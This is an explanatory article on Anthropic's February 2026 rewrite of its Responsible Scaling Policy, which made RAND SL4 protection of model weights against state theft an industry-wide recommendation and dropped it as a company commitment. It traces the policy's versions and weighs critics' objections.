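# Anthropic's 2026 change to its policy on protecting model weights from theft by states

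## Why model weights need protecting, and how security levels are defined

Until 24 February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, said in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that models with certain dangerous capabilities would need security able to stop state-level attackers from stealing their weights. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect that day, includes that level of security only in its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

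The RSP is Anthropic's voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The company first published it in September 2023 and describes version 3.0 as a "comprehensive rewrite" in the policy's version history.

### What a thief gets

A large AI model is stored as a huge file of numbers called weights. Training uses large amounts of data to adjust the weights until the model performs well. The weights therefore hold everything the model has learned to do.

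Model weights are far more expensive to produce than to use. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Reproducing such a model requires computing power on that scale, the training data and the developer's methods. Someone who already has the weights needs only computers to run them on and the model's architecture (the layout of the network), which a thief might infer from the weights. The estimated cost of running them in 2024 was less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

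Stolen weights also come without most of the safeguards, which are part of the developer's systems and not the model file. When customers use a model through those systems, separate classifiers check inputs and outputs and block dangerous material, and staff can fix a weakness within days or weeks of finding it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that someone running stolen weights on outside computers would have "persistent and unfettered access". Persistent access matters because, according to Anthropic, a model contributes much more to weapons development through long series of exchanges than through any single answer.

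Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is one safeguard that remains in the weights after they are stolen, but it offers little protection. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that a modest amount of further training, known as fine-tuning, would probably make such safeguards easy to bypass or remove.

A developer cannot recall a leaked copy of a model's weights. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

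Model weights are much easier to protect than a developer's research ideas. The files are huge, which makes copying them easier to notice, and few people who work with a model need to read the whole file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that ideas sit in code, documents and people's heads, and can leak in conversation. Not every model's weights need protecting, however. RAND limits its advice to weights that someone has judged critical to secure, for instance because the model's abilities endanger the public. If a developer has already published a model's weights, guarding its own copy doesn't keep them secret.

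### Why a state is a different opponent

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the same RAND report, gives the fullest public comparison of possible thieves. It sorts attackers into five classes by people, time, money and prior access. The strong criminal group has ten experienced professionals working for several months on up to $1 million. The ordinary state operation has a hundred people working for a year on up to $10 million. Those hundred include specialists in recruiting human sources and in physical operations, and they have legal cover and the state's access to communications networks.

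The budgets probably understate the gap. RAND notes that a state reuses the tools it builds, so each further operation costs far less than the tools did. RAND also expects leading states to hold large numbers of zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the maker and the defenders and therefore unpatched, along with other capabilities that may be years ahead of public knowledge. A company facing such an opponent has to plan for some of its defences failing.

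The experts RAND consulted broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. An employee with a grudge has access but few resources. A state can combine its resources with an insider's access by recruiting or pressuring an employee, or by getting its own candidate hired.

The RAND team interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and looked for real-world cases of each kind of attack. The experts agreed much more about criminals than about states. In the report's detailed assessment, eight of 38 routes to the weights are probably closed to non-state attackers but open to states, though the summary gives the number as "about a dozen". Many of the national security specialists said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If they are right, the absence of publicly known attacks on a company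 is weak evidence that its weights are safe.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND paired each class of attacker with a security level (SL), the protection a system needs to stop that class. The budgets are rough upper limits for a single operation.

| Level | What the system can do | Indicative attacker | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely stop amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 |
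| SL2 | Likely stop most professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Likely stop cybercrime syndicates or insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, for several months; or an insider with fewer resources but significant access | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Likely stop most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from varied professions, for a year, with state resources | Up to $10 million |
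| SL5 | Plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, for years | Up to $1 billion |

RAND defines the levels by outcomes. It also lists concrete measures for each level, but warns that the lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a company could implement every measure on the SL4 list and still fall short of SL4. The experts largely agreed on the lists for SL1 and SL2. They disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the operations SL5 is meant to counter.

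SL4 and SL5 both concern attacks by states, often the same states, but they differ in how badly the state wants a particular set of weights. According to Nevo and colleagues, the top cyber-capable nations can each mount SL4 operations more than 100 times a year, while SL5 operations are the few that the most capable states prioritize above all others. A company with SL4 security has a good chance of withstanding an intelligence service that treats it as one target among many. If that service's government decides that the company's model is among the few things it most wants, the company faces an SL5 threat. The budget ceiling for an operation rises tenfold from SL3 to SL4 and a hundredfold from SL4 to SL5.

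RAND asks for four independent layers of security at SL4, with the critical protections built into hardware because software can no longer be trusted at those points. At SL5 it asks for eight layers, protection equivalent to that for Top Secret material, and weights kept on a completely isolated network except when the model is serving users. RAND's wording weakens at this level, from "can likely thwart" to "could plausibly be claimed to thwart", and in 2024 it considered SL5 not yet achievable.

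Even a system at SL4 is only expected to stop most standard state operations, and RAND points out that repeated attempts raise the odds that one gets through. As a hypothetical example, if a system had a 90% chance of stopping each operation and a state made five independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the scale's five levels for weights and based a parallel set for research ideas on them.

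### How the old policy tied security to capability

RAND wrote its security levels partly with policies like Anthropic's in mind, because those policies matched safeguards to risk but did not yet define concrete security measures. Anthropic had its own set of levels, the AI Safety Level (ASL) Standards. Each level has a Deployment Standard, which deals with misuse by people who have ordinary access to the model, and a Security Standard, which deals with theft. The ASL levels do not officially correspond to RAND's, although Anthropic names the RAND report among the guidance it would follow where appropriate.

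A model needed stronger safeguards once it reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which the existing safeguards would no longer be enough. Version 2.2 of the RSP, the last before the rewrite, has four thresholds. The lower of those for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, called CBRN-3, is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such weapons and use them. A model past that threshold needed both halves of ASL-3. A model able to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only Anthropic researcher needed the ASL-3 Security Standard and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. The other two thresholds pointed to ASL-4. Anthropic described the security half of ASL-4 as protection against state-level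 adversaries but never specified it in detail.

Anthropic tested each notably more capable model. If it could show that the model was comfortably below the thresholds, the baseline ASL-2 Standard stayed in place, with security that "can likely thwart most opportunistic attackers". If it could not, it had to treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold, which meant putting the ASL-3 safeguards in place and running a second assessment to confirm that the model did not already need ASL-4.

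Anthropic also wrote down what it would do if it could not meet the ASL-3 Security Standard in time. It would first look for interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as moving the weights to a single-purpose isolated network. Failing that, it would delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model of comparable or greater capability until the standard was in place. Anthropic expected the harsher steps to be rare. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer would decide at each stage, and they had to report their decisions to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

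### The ASL-3 Security Standard

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold. It had not established that the model had done so, and it presented the step as a precaution it might reverse.

The standard requires the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic reported more than 100 new security controls to meet it. Anyone who needs access to the weights must authenticate with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so that copying such a large file would take long enough for someone to notice. Anthropic called its version of this control preliminary.

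Under the policy, Anthropic also expected roughly 5–10% of employees to do security or security-adjacent work. At activation, it put the figure at 5.2%. Headcount is a measure of effort, and this figure depends on which roles are counted as "security-adjacent".

Anthropic says the standard covers politically motivated hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, its own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. The standard excludes states that target Anthropic specifically, and about ten non-state groups with state-like resources or backing.

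The entry for employees is narrower than it looks. Until May 2025, the only insiders Anthropic explicitly excluded from ASL-3 were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2, effective 14 May 2025, excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had compromised them, and defined them as anyone who has standing access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic called this revision minor, but it was substantial for the people closest to the weights. RAND's SL3 covers insiders and gives a senior member of the research team as its example. Such a person could well fall outside ASL-3 as Anthropic redefined it in the month it first applied the standard. The two-person approval rule still restricts such an employee, but after the revision Anthropic no longer had to show that its protection against them was strong.

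Anthropic left out targeted state attacks for a different reason, which follows from the thresholds. A model that can help a science graduate build a weapon adds little to a state that already employs weapons experts, so Anthropic reasoned that theft by such a state would not meaningfully increase the harm it could do. This reasoning does not account for a state passing the weights on or losing them to someone else. It also depends on a test result that each new model could overturn. The exclusion would no longer be justified once a model could substantially help a state's own weapons programme or dramatically speed up AI development. Anthropic had reserved ASL-4 for such models.

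## What the policy said before and after February 2026

### The 2023 sketch

Anthropic first described security against states in September 2023, in a section of version 1.0 headed "Early Thoughts on ASL-4 and Higher". It wrote that stealing an ASL-4 model should be "prohibitively costly for state-level actors", even with help from a significant number of employees and from the model itself. Its examples of protections included rooms built to the physical standards that spy agencies use, software protection fit for Top Secret material, and confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while a chip processes it. Anthropic expected all this to need new security research and several years of planning.

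The list was not a commitment; Anthropic called it "a possible sketch" and thought it too early to define ASL-4 with any confidence. The firm promises in its first policy were about process. Anthropic would define ASL-4 capabilities, and tests for them, before it trained a model that needed ASL-3. It would pause whenever its ability to build stronger models outpaced its ability to meet the matching safety procedures, and it would manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

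In a footnote, Anthropic also ruled out relaxing a model's safety level because of what other companies had built. If their models posed a catastrophic risk, it said, that did not make it "acceptable for ours to". The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic could then imagine loosening its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments.

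### The requirement as it stood in 2025

Version 2.0 of the policy, from October 2024, set a single threshold for AI that could do AI research. A model that reached it needed at least ASL-3 security. Anthropic "expected" to need protection against theft by states as well, especially if the model dramatically sped up AI progress, but did not require it.

The wording became firmer in March 2025 with version 2.1, in which Anthropic split the research threshold in two and added a second weapons threshold. Version 2.2, two months later, kept the same text. The upper research threshold, AI R&D-5, required "at minimum" the ASL-4 Security Standard, and Anthropic thought something stronger might prove necessary. For the upper weapons threshold, CBRN-4, Anthropic wrote only that it expected to need the ASL-4 standards and planned to explain them in a future update.

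So the policy contained a requirement for automated research and a forecast for weapons. For every threshold, including these two, Anthropic also committed to identifying and describing the necessary safeguards "at minimum before training or deploying any model that reaches that threshold".

Two older protections had weakened by then. In 2023 Anthropic wanted ASL-3 security to be good enough that states could not steal a model "without significant expense", but the ASL-3 standard it applied in 2025 did not cover states that target the company. In version 2.1 Anthropic also dropped its promise to define tests for each safety level before reaching the level below it, explaining that dangerous capabilities do not arrive grouped in neat levels. By then it had defined the capabilities that would require ASL-4, but not the security measures.

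Version 2.2 also had an escape clause, in a footnote to the rules for amending the policy. If another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own models would add little to the total risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. This is close to the argument Anthropic rejected in its 2023 footnote.

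### The text of version 3.0

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its single list of required safeguards with two columns. One contains the company's own plan, which it expects to carry out whatever others do. The other contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. RAND's SL4 appears only in the industry recommendations, in two places.

| Threshold in version 3.0 | Security under version 2.2 | Company plan in version 3.0 | Industry-wide recommendation in version 3.0 |
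|---|---|---|---|
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | ASL-4 expected (CBRN-4) | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses of the model; policy advice on the most worrying threats | Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", depending on which attackers are outside a credible governance regime |
| Automated research and development | At least ASL-4 (AI R&D-5) | "Moonshot" security research; logs of all critical AI development work; alignment assessments; stronger internal testing of safeguards; externally reviewed Risk Reports | Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", set against the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible regime; protection from insiders with the highest access |

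In both rows, Anthropic recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that its model will not make catastrophe significantly more likely, whether through ordinary use or theft. Anthropic estimates that this argument would probably require SL4 security.

The estimate also depends on politics, since the necessary security could fall as more developers or states joined a credible safety regime and no longer had to treat one another as threats to their weights. It could also rise, because stealing a model able to automate AI research could easily become a top priority for some states, and protecting against that would require SL5 rather than SL4. For automated research, Anthropic wants a strong argument that even teams backed by "top-tier states" would gain little from theft. Anthropic had allowed for a higher requirement in 2025, when it wrote that AI R&D-5 might need more than ASL-4.

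The "moonshot" projects in the company plan come closest to that ambition. They are to explore unconventional ways of reaching "unprecedented levels of security against the world's best-resourced attackers". Anthropic promises to fund and complete this research, but the research may not produce a defence that works, and the plan sets no level of security that Anthropic must reach before it trains or releases such a model. The logging is a more immediate measure, in which Anthropic plans to collect records of all critical development work in one place and have AI search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems. That should help it notice a theft from inside, but it is only one part of what SL4 requires.

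Version 3.0 has two more rows, for less advanced weapons help and for sabotage by AI systems. In both, Anthropic says it expects to meet the industry-wide recommendation itself but does not guarantee it. In the two rows that mention SL4, it makes no prediction for novel weapons, and for automated research it says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risk.

### How the thresholds changed

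Anthropic redrew the thresholds at the same time, so the old and new rows do not match exactly.

The CBRN-4 threshold covered substantial help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Anthropic's working test was whether a model could raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. In version 3.0, Anthropic widened the threshold to include non-state teams by replacing state programmes with "threat actors", for example moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It also narrowed the threshold by removing nuclear and radiological weapons and requiring that the weapons have the potential for damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

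AI R&D-5 had a numerical definition based on effective compute, which combines the computing power spent on training with improvements in method. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024 computing power grew about 4.2-fold a year, while better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8 and improvements made after the main training run a factor of 3. Multiplied together, these give about 35-fold growth a year. A model would cross the threshold if AI progress sped up so much that two years of such growth happened in one, an increase of 35², or roughly 1,000-fold.

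In version 3.0 Anthropic kept the idea of two years of progress in one but dropped the calculation. The threshold became whether a model "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". As written, the threshold also covers fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development, but Anthropic currently tests only for AI research.

### How far this was a demotion

"Demotion" is a fair word for what happened to state-proof security, but the old commitment was less solid than the word suggests.

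Anthropic never published the promised explanation of ASL-4, and in version 3.0 it gave up on listing controls for future capability levels, an approach it had found "overly rigid". This ended its duty to write the ASL-4 Security Standard before training a model that needed it. It did not remove a standard that an auditor could have checked, because the policy had only a phrase about state-level adversaries.

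Anthropic also never equated ASL-4 with RAND's SL4. Outside analysts did, including GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Their reading is reasonable because both levels concern attacks by states. But a finished ASL-4 might have been stricter than SL4, since the 2023 sketch included protection fit for Top Secret material, which RAND asks for only at SL5. The new text is more precise here because RAND has published a definition of SL4 that outsiders can use.

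The old requirement was also conditional, because of the escape clause. Anthropic overlooks this when it describes the previous policy as binding "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". But Anthropic could use the clause only if a real competitor had passed a threshold, or was about to, with weaker safeguards. Under version 3.0, it can go ahead without SL4 even if no competitor is in that position. Anthropic worries that careful developers will pause while careless ones carry on, though it says this situation "has not yet arisen".

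The detailed rules on pausing are the weakest support for the claim that Anthropic gave up a firm promise, because they covered only missing ASL-3 safeguards and had no matching procedure for ASL-4. But version 2.2 still allowed Anthropic to deploy or even store a model only if the model was comfortably below every threshold, or if the ASL-3 safeguards were in place and the model was well short of the next set of thresholds. A model past CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5 would meet neither condition, so Anthropic was not free to carry on with it.

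The commitment therefore weakened most clearly for automated research, where what the policy had required "at minimum" became a recommendation. For novel weapons, Anthropic replaced a forecast about its own security with one about what the industry would need.

### When Anthropic still promises to wait

Appendix A of version 3.0 contains the promises that depend on competitors. They also depend on whether a model is "highly capable", which Anthropic defines by the automated research threshold.

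The SL4 recommendation comes closest to binding Anthropic when the company has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In that case, Anthropic will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its industry-wide recommendations. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

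Anthropic also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of its own. It must then at least match how much they reduce risk overall, as far as it can judge. If those competitors had reached SL4, Anthropic would face strong pressure to reach it too, but the standard is their overall risk reduction, not a particular security level.

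Anthropic makes no promise to delay in the case between these two, a close race in which at least one serious competitor has weak safeguards or nobody can tell how good the safeguards are. Both promises apply only when the evidence is clear or strong. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which scenario applies.

Anthropic makes a weaker promise for models of any capability. If a competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but it will not necessarily delay anything to do so.

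### A worked example

Suppose Anthropic builds a model that crosses the novel-weapons threshold under both definitions but falls short of automating AI research. The company has ASL-3 security and nothing stronger. A competitor has a similar model with weaker protection.

Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to describe the necessary safeguards before training or deploying the model. If it discovered only after training that the model had crossed the threshold, it had already missed the first of those deadlines. Anthropic expected the model to need ASL-4 safeguards, but it could still conclude that something less would do. Until the safeguards were in place, the model did not meet the policy's conditions for deployment or storage. However, the careless competitor allowed Anthropic to use the escape clause. Because the clause was attached to the rules for amending the policy, lowering the safeguards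 would presumably have required board approval, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Without that competitor, Anthropic had to build the stronger security, hold the model back or rewrite the policy openly.

Under version 3.0, Anthropic would extend its ASL-3-level protections to more of the ways people might use the model for weapons work. It would also advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats. It could then train, store and release the model without improving its security against states. The same would be true without the competitor, because Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead covers only highly capable models, and this one does not qualify.

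Version 3.0 adds disclosure requirements. If the model is significantly more capable than those in the last Risk Report, Anthropic must publish an explanation, at release, of how the model changes the risk analysis. The next Risk Report, due within six months of the last, must discuss whether the model has crossed the threshold and, where relevant, whether Anthropic believes it meets the industry-wide standard. It must also estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. An honest report on this model would have to address the gap between ASL-3 and SL4, although Anthropic can redact sensitive details.

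Anthropic makes a marginal-risk argument if it judges the danger from such models across the industry to be high and defends its release partly on the ground that the competitor's model already exists. In the Risk Report, Anthropic must then compare the two companies' models and safeguards, explain how the comparison affected the decision, state the benefits of going ahead and list what it did to press for regulation. If the argument plays a major role, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report. This is stricter in one way than version 2.2, which gave the Trust only a consultative role in amending the policy.

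Anthropic could also argue that the risk is acceptable in itself, for instance because few groups could both steal the weights and build the weapon. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer would then make the decision themselves and inform the board and the Trust afterwards. The stronger check therefore applies only when Anthropic concedes that the danger is high and justifies its decision by what others are doing.

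### Amendments since February 2026

Anthropic had amended the policy four times by July 2026. In version 3.4, effective 8 July, the two passages on SL4 are the same as in version 3.0, but the thresholds that determine when they apply are different.

Anthropic set out two tests for automated research in version 3.1, in April. A model crosses the threshold if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A model also crosses it if AI capabilities advance at double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, provided automation is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend could lead to even faster progress.

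Anthropic made the second test harder to meet in version 3.4. Progress must now also be double the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic saw before AI contributed significantly to the research. In a hypothetical case, progress used to run at 10 units a year and would now have slowed to 6 without AI, but AI keeps it at 12. That is double the expected rate, so it could meet the threshold under version 3.1, but version 3.4 would require a rate of 20. Anthropic explained that it wants to capture the start of dramatic self-accelerating progress, and that the trend may simply continue if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes. A model could still make AI research twice as fast as it would otherwise be without triggering the SL4 recommendation.

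Version 3.3 changed the weapons threshold in May. Anthropic's test is now whether a model can replace scarce human experts. The model must enable a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes to design and deploy a weapon from start to finish, without recruiting one of the perhaps few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. That is more demanding than "significantly help", but the harm need only be comparable to that of COVID-19, not far beyond it.

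Since version 3.2, in April, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and any reviewers need its approval. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified in Appendix A that it remains free to pause in situations the appendix does not cover. In version 3.4, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases, which leaves the decision with the company.

A later change to the policy narrowed what outsiders will learn about theft risks. Version 3.0 required Risk Reports to cover a model that Anthropic used only internally if it posed significant extra risk under any threshold, including the one for novel weapons. By version 3.4, the policy required this only for risks from misaligned AI or automated research. Thieves can steal an unreleased model's weights too, but if the model crossed only the weapons threshold, Anthropic would not have to report on it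 until release.

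## Anthropic's reasons and the objections to them

Anthropic explained the rewrite in an announcement on the day version 3.0 took effect. Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, published a longer defence the same day, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He stressed that the views in it were his own and not the company's.

Anthropic's and Karnofsky's accounts partly overlap. Anthropic gives three reasons: tests that cannot show clearly whether a model is dangerous, a political climate that has turned against regulation, and requirements that are very hard for one company to meet alone. Karnofsky is blunter about the requirements and adds two reasons that are not in the announcement: the old policy put pressure on Anthropic's judgement of risk, and its emphasis on weights may have drawn effort away from more ordinary security work.

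Most critics wrote about the pause pledge, Anthropic's apparent promise to stop developing and releasing models whose risks it could not contain. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was the main critic to discuss weight security at length in the comments on Karnofsky's post. The pledge matters to weight security because a company that will not pause can miss a security standard and still keep developing and releasing models.

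### Whether state-proof security was achievable

According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the upper weapons and research thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect weights from state-backed programmes in that time without either pausing development, potentially for years, or putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar. The second option could mean, for example, offering models only in very limited settings.

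Anthropic is more tentative in its announcement, where it says the strongest protections in the old policy "might prove outright impossible" without collective action. Anthropic and Karnofsky support their case with the same passage from RAND, which wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

But the recommendation that Anthropic declined to adopt unilaterally was for SL4, not SL5. A company could fall short of SL5 and still reach SL4, so RAND's conclusion about SL5 doesn't establish whether SL4 was feasible.

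Karnofsky, citing RAND, says the measures become extreme if the weights become a top target for the best-resourced states. The quotation is still relevant to automated research, since some states might make stealing a model capable of it a top priority. The argument is weaker for novel weapons, where Anthropic estimates that roughly SL4 would be enough. Even for automated research, being unable to reach SL5 is no reason to avoid committing to SL4, which would still stop many attempts.

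Other sources offer some evidence that SL4 is too hard. Lisa Thiergart, in her talk *Security*, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4, though she warned that none of this is public. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* cites experts who believe that commercial products and standard practice cannot currently protect internet-connected systems from states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that protecting research ideas from highly capable states could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and restrictions on travel and remote work. Some of those measures might need government support and years of preparation. Ideas are harder to protect than weights, so protecting weights alone at SL4 would probably require less.

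Protecting the weights from states is costly because a company that sells access to its best model needs copies of the weights on many machines, and a state could steal them from any of those machines. A commenter under Karnofsky's post pointed out that the US government already uses Claude to process classified information, so somebody must be able to run it securely. Another replied that a secure government copy is little help while the same weights are also stored in ordinary data centres connected to the internet. To remove those copies, Anthropic would have to shut down its consumer product and lose, by that commenter's rough guess, 99% of its income.

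Specialists are still working towards the higher level, SL5. An essay for IFP, an American think tank, by researchers who wrote RAND's report on weights, proposes a national sprint to reach it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is the first revision of a data-centre standard for that level, and its aims include keeping developers productive. This work suggests that state-proof security requires a long engineering programme that someone has to start. It also lends some support to Anthropic, since one company cannot organise a national sprint.

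The hardest evidence for Anthropic to explain is its own earlier position. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company said it believed its required safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning", and the table directly below included ASL-4 security. In the same month, Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reported in TIME that the company considered itself vulnerable to state-level attackers but aimed to have sufficient defences by the time it needed ASL-4. Anthropic withdrew the requirement nine months later.

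Karnofsky's account makes the earlier confidence look even weaker. He began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, three months before Anthropic published version 2.2. He also says that when he first promoted such policies in 2023, before he joined Anthropic, he already thought security against states was unachievable if powerful AI arrived very soon. He backed the goal anyway, hoping that companies would agree it was desirable, start work and eventually "figure something out".

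The 2025 statement and the 2026 reversal do not strictly contradict each other, because in 2025 Anthropic made success depend on investment and planning and set no date. But Anthropic had predicted in 2023 that the work would take several years, and RAND had warned in 2024 that if AI advanced quickly, sufficient security would require much greater investment, starting immediately. Karnofsky says the company prepared for ASL-4 without the urgency that had driven it towards ASL-3. Staff could try long shots that would probably waste resources, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. If two years was too little time by 2026, that was partly because Anthropic had not used the preceding years to prepare. Neither Karnofsky nor the company has estimated what SL4 would cost or how long it would take, and a reader would need those estimates to judge the claim.

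Habryka agrees with Anthropic that the goal was unrealistic, and he bases his complaint on this. He says he told people for years that no company could secure its model weights against states without drastic measures, and that Anthropic would change the requirement before having to meet it. He says Anthropic employees told him that the company was on track and would pause if it failed. He considers the episode serious evidence against Anthropic's ability to judge how hard a safety problem is, in a field where the difficulty was well known.

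He also thinks the promise misled others. People who wanted the United States to build powerful AI before China told him that theft would not be a problem because Anthropic had committed to preventing it. A commenter familiar with the security field doubted that the effect was large, because they had never heard anyone cite Anthropic's policy in discussions of SL5. Habryka answered that he meant people outside computer security, who had relied on the company's word. His account relies on his memory of private conversations, although Perrigo's report confirms that Anthropic was publicly aiming for such defences.

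### The danger of falling behind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) mainly makes a collective action argument. If one developer stops to build safeguards while others continue without them, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development. The developer that stopped loses its ability to do safety research, and the world may end up less safe.

This argument applies reasonably well to theft. Suppose three companies have equally capable models and two of them guard the weights badly. A state that wants such a model will steal it from one of those two, so heavy spending on security by the third company does the world little good. The reasoning fails if the third company's model is well ahead of the others, because a thief could not get the same abilities anywhere else. Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead covers only part of this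 case, because it applies only to models that can automate research.

Theft also undermines the reason for staying ahead. Habryka replied to people who wanted to beat China that China would steal the weights of any very powerful model. If he is right, an American company without security against states has little lasting advantage over a rival state, however fast it works. It would still keep its lead over commercial competitors that do not steal, so the collective-action argument is a stronger reason to stay ahead of careless companies than of hostile governments.

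Karnofsky describes the problem somewhat differently from Anthropic. He does not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, and he rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it could trust the other to do the same. He believes some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. He expects that, in the current political environment, a company that paused to raise the alarm would look deluded and help its rivals raise money and recruit.

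One commenter objected that Karnofsky was judging the commitment at the wrong moment, because such a commitment always looks harmful once the race is under way, just as nuclear retaliation does nothing for a country that has already been struck. The commitment is meant to influence what others do beforehand, and it works only if they believe the company will keep it even when keeping it hurts. The commenter was unsure whether a credible commitment would have prevented the race, but argued that the failure of one nobody could rely on does not show that it wouldn't have. The logic is fair, but for weight security it requires competitors who would have slowed down or spent more because Anthropic did, and Karnofsky argues that at least some would not.

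In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), GovAI researchers Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, and argue that if only strong regulation can solve it, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for such regulation. They acknowledge that the company has taken some steps in that direction and faces a difficult political environment, but judge that it is doing less than its own reasoning implies it should.

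Anthropic answers that government action is necessary and achievable but has become "a long-term project". Karnofsky adds that the new policy at least sends regulators the accurate message that companies cannot keep the risks low by themselves. He concedes that regulators might instead dismiss the industry recommendations as empty talk, since the company making them does not plan to follow them alone. This objection is especially strong for SL4, because a legislator considering whether to require it can now point out that one of the developers most concerned about safety has declined to promise it.

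### Pressure to find that models are safe

Karnofsky writes that under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the upper thresholds would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down, with little visible benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he did not want to keep relying on people to resist that pressure.

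When tests don't settle whether a model's risk is high or low, the cost of acting on one conclusion can easily influence which one a company chooses. Anthropic reports that its models pass most of the biological tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests does not show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, and the results were also ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

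A critic commenting on Karnofsky's post accepted this description but drew the opposite lesson. The critic argued that if a company cannot be trusted to report a danger because the report would have serious consequences for the company, then its ability to govern itself is in doubt, and reducing those consequences does not fix that. The company would still want to release its models, the critic said, and the conflict between safety and commercial success would grow as they improved. Karnofsky replied that he was describing ordinary psychological pressure, like the reluctance to admit a mistake, and not instructions from executives. He did not regard such pressure as a failure of governance.

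That reply doesn't answer the critic's point, because psychological pressure can bias a finding as effectively as an order can. Karnofsky is still probably right that people report bad news more honestly when the consequences are smaller. But the change also removes much of the reason for wanting the news, because an accurate finding no longer automatically obliges Anthropic to protect its weights against states.

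Anthropic could also have kept the requirement and let an outsider decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Williams and Freund note that under the new policy Anthropic still judges its own progress, and outside review becomes compulsory only under narrow conditions. Karnofsky defends this by arguing that outside review is high-stakes and untested. A reviewer would see highly sensitive information, and Anthropic would have little recourse if the reviewer's public verdict were unreasonable. Independent candidates are also hard to find, partly because many Anthropic employees belong to the same social circles as AI safety researchers and could become major donors to the organisations that might do the reviewing. These are good reasons to introduce outside review carefully, but they do not explain why Anthropic had to drop the security requirement first.

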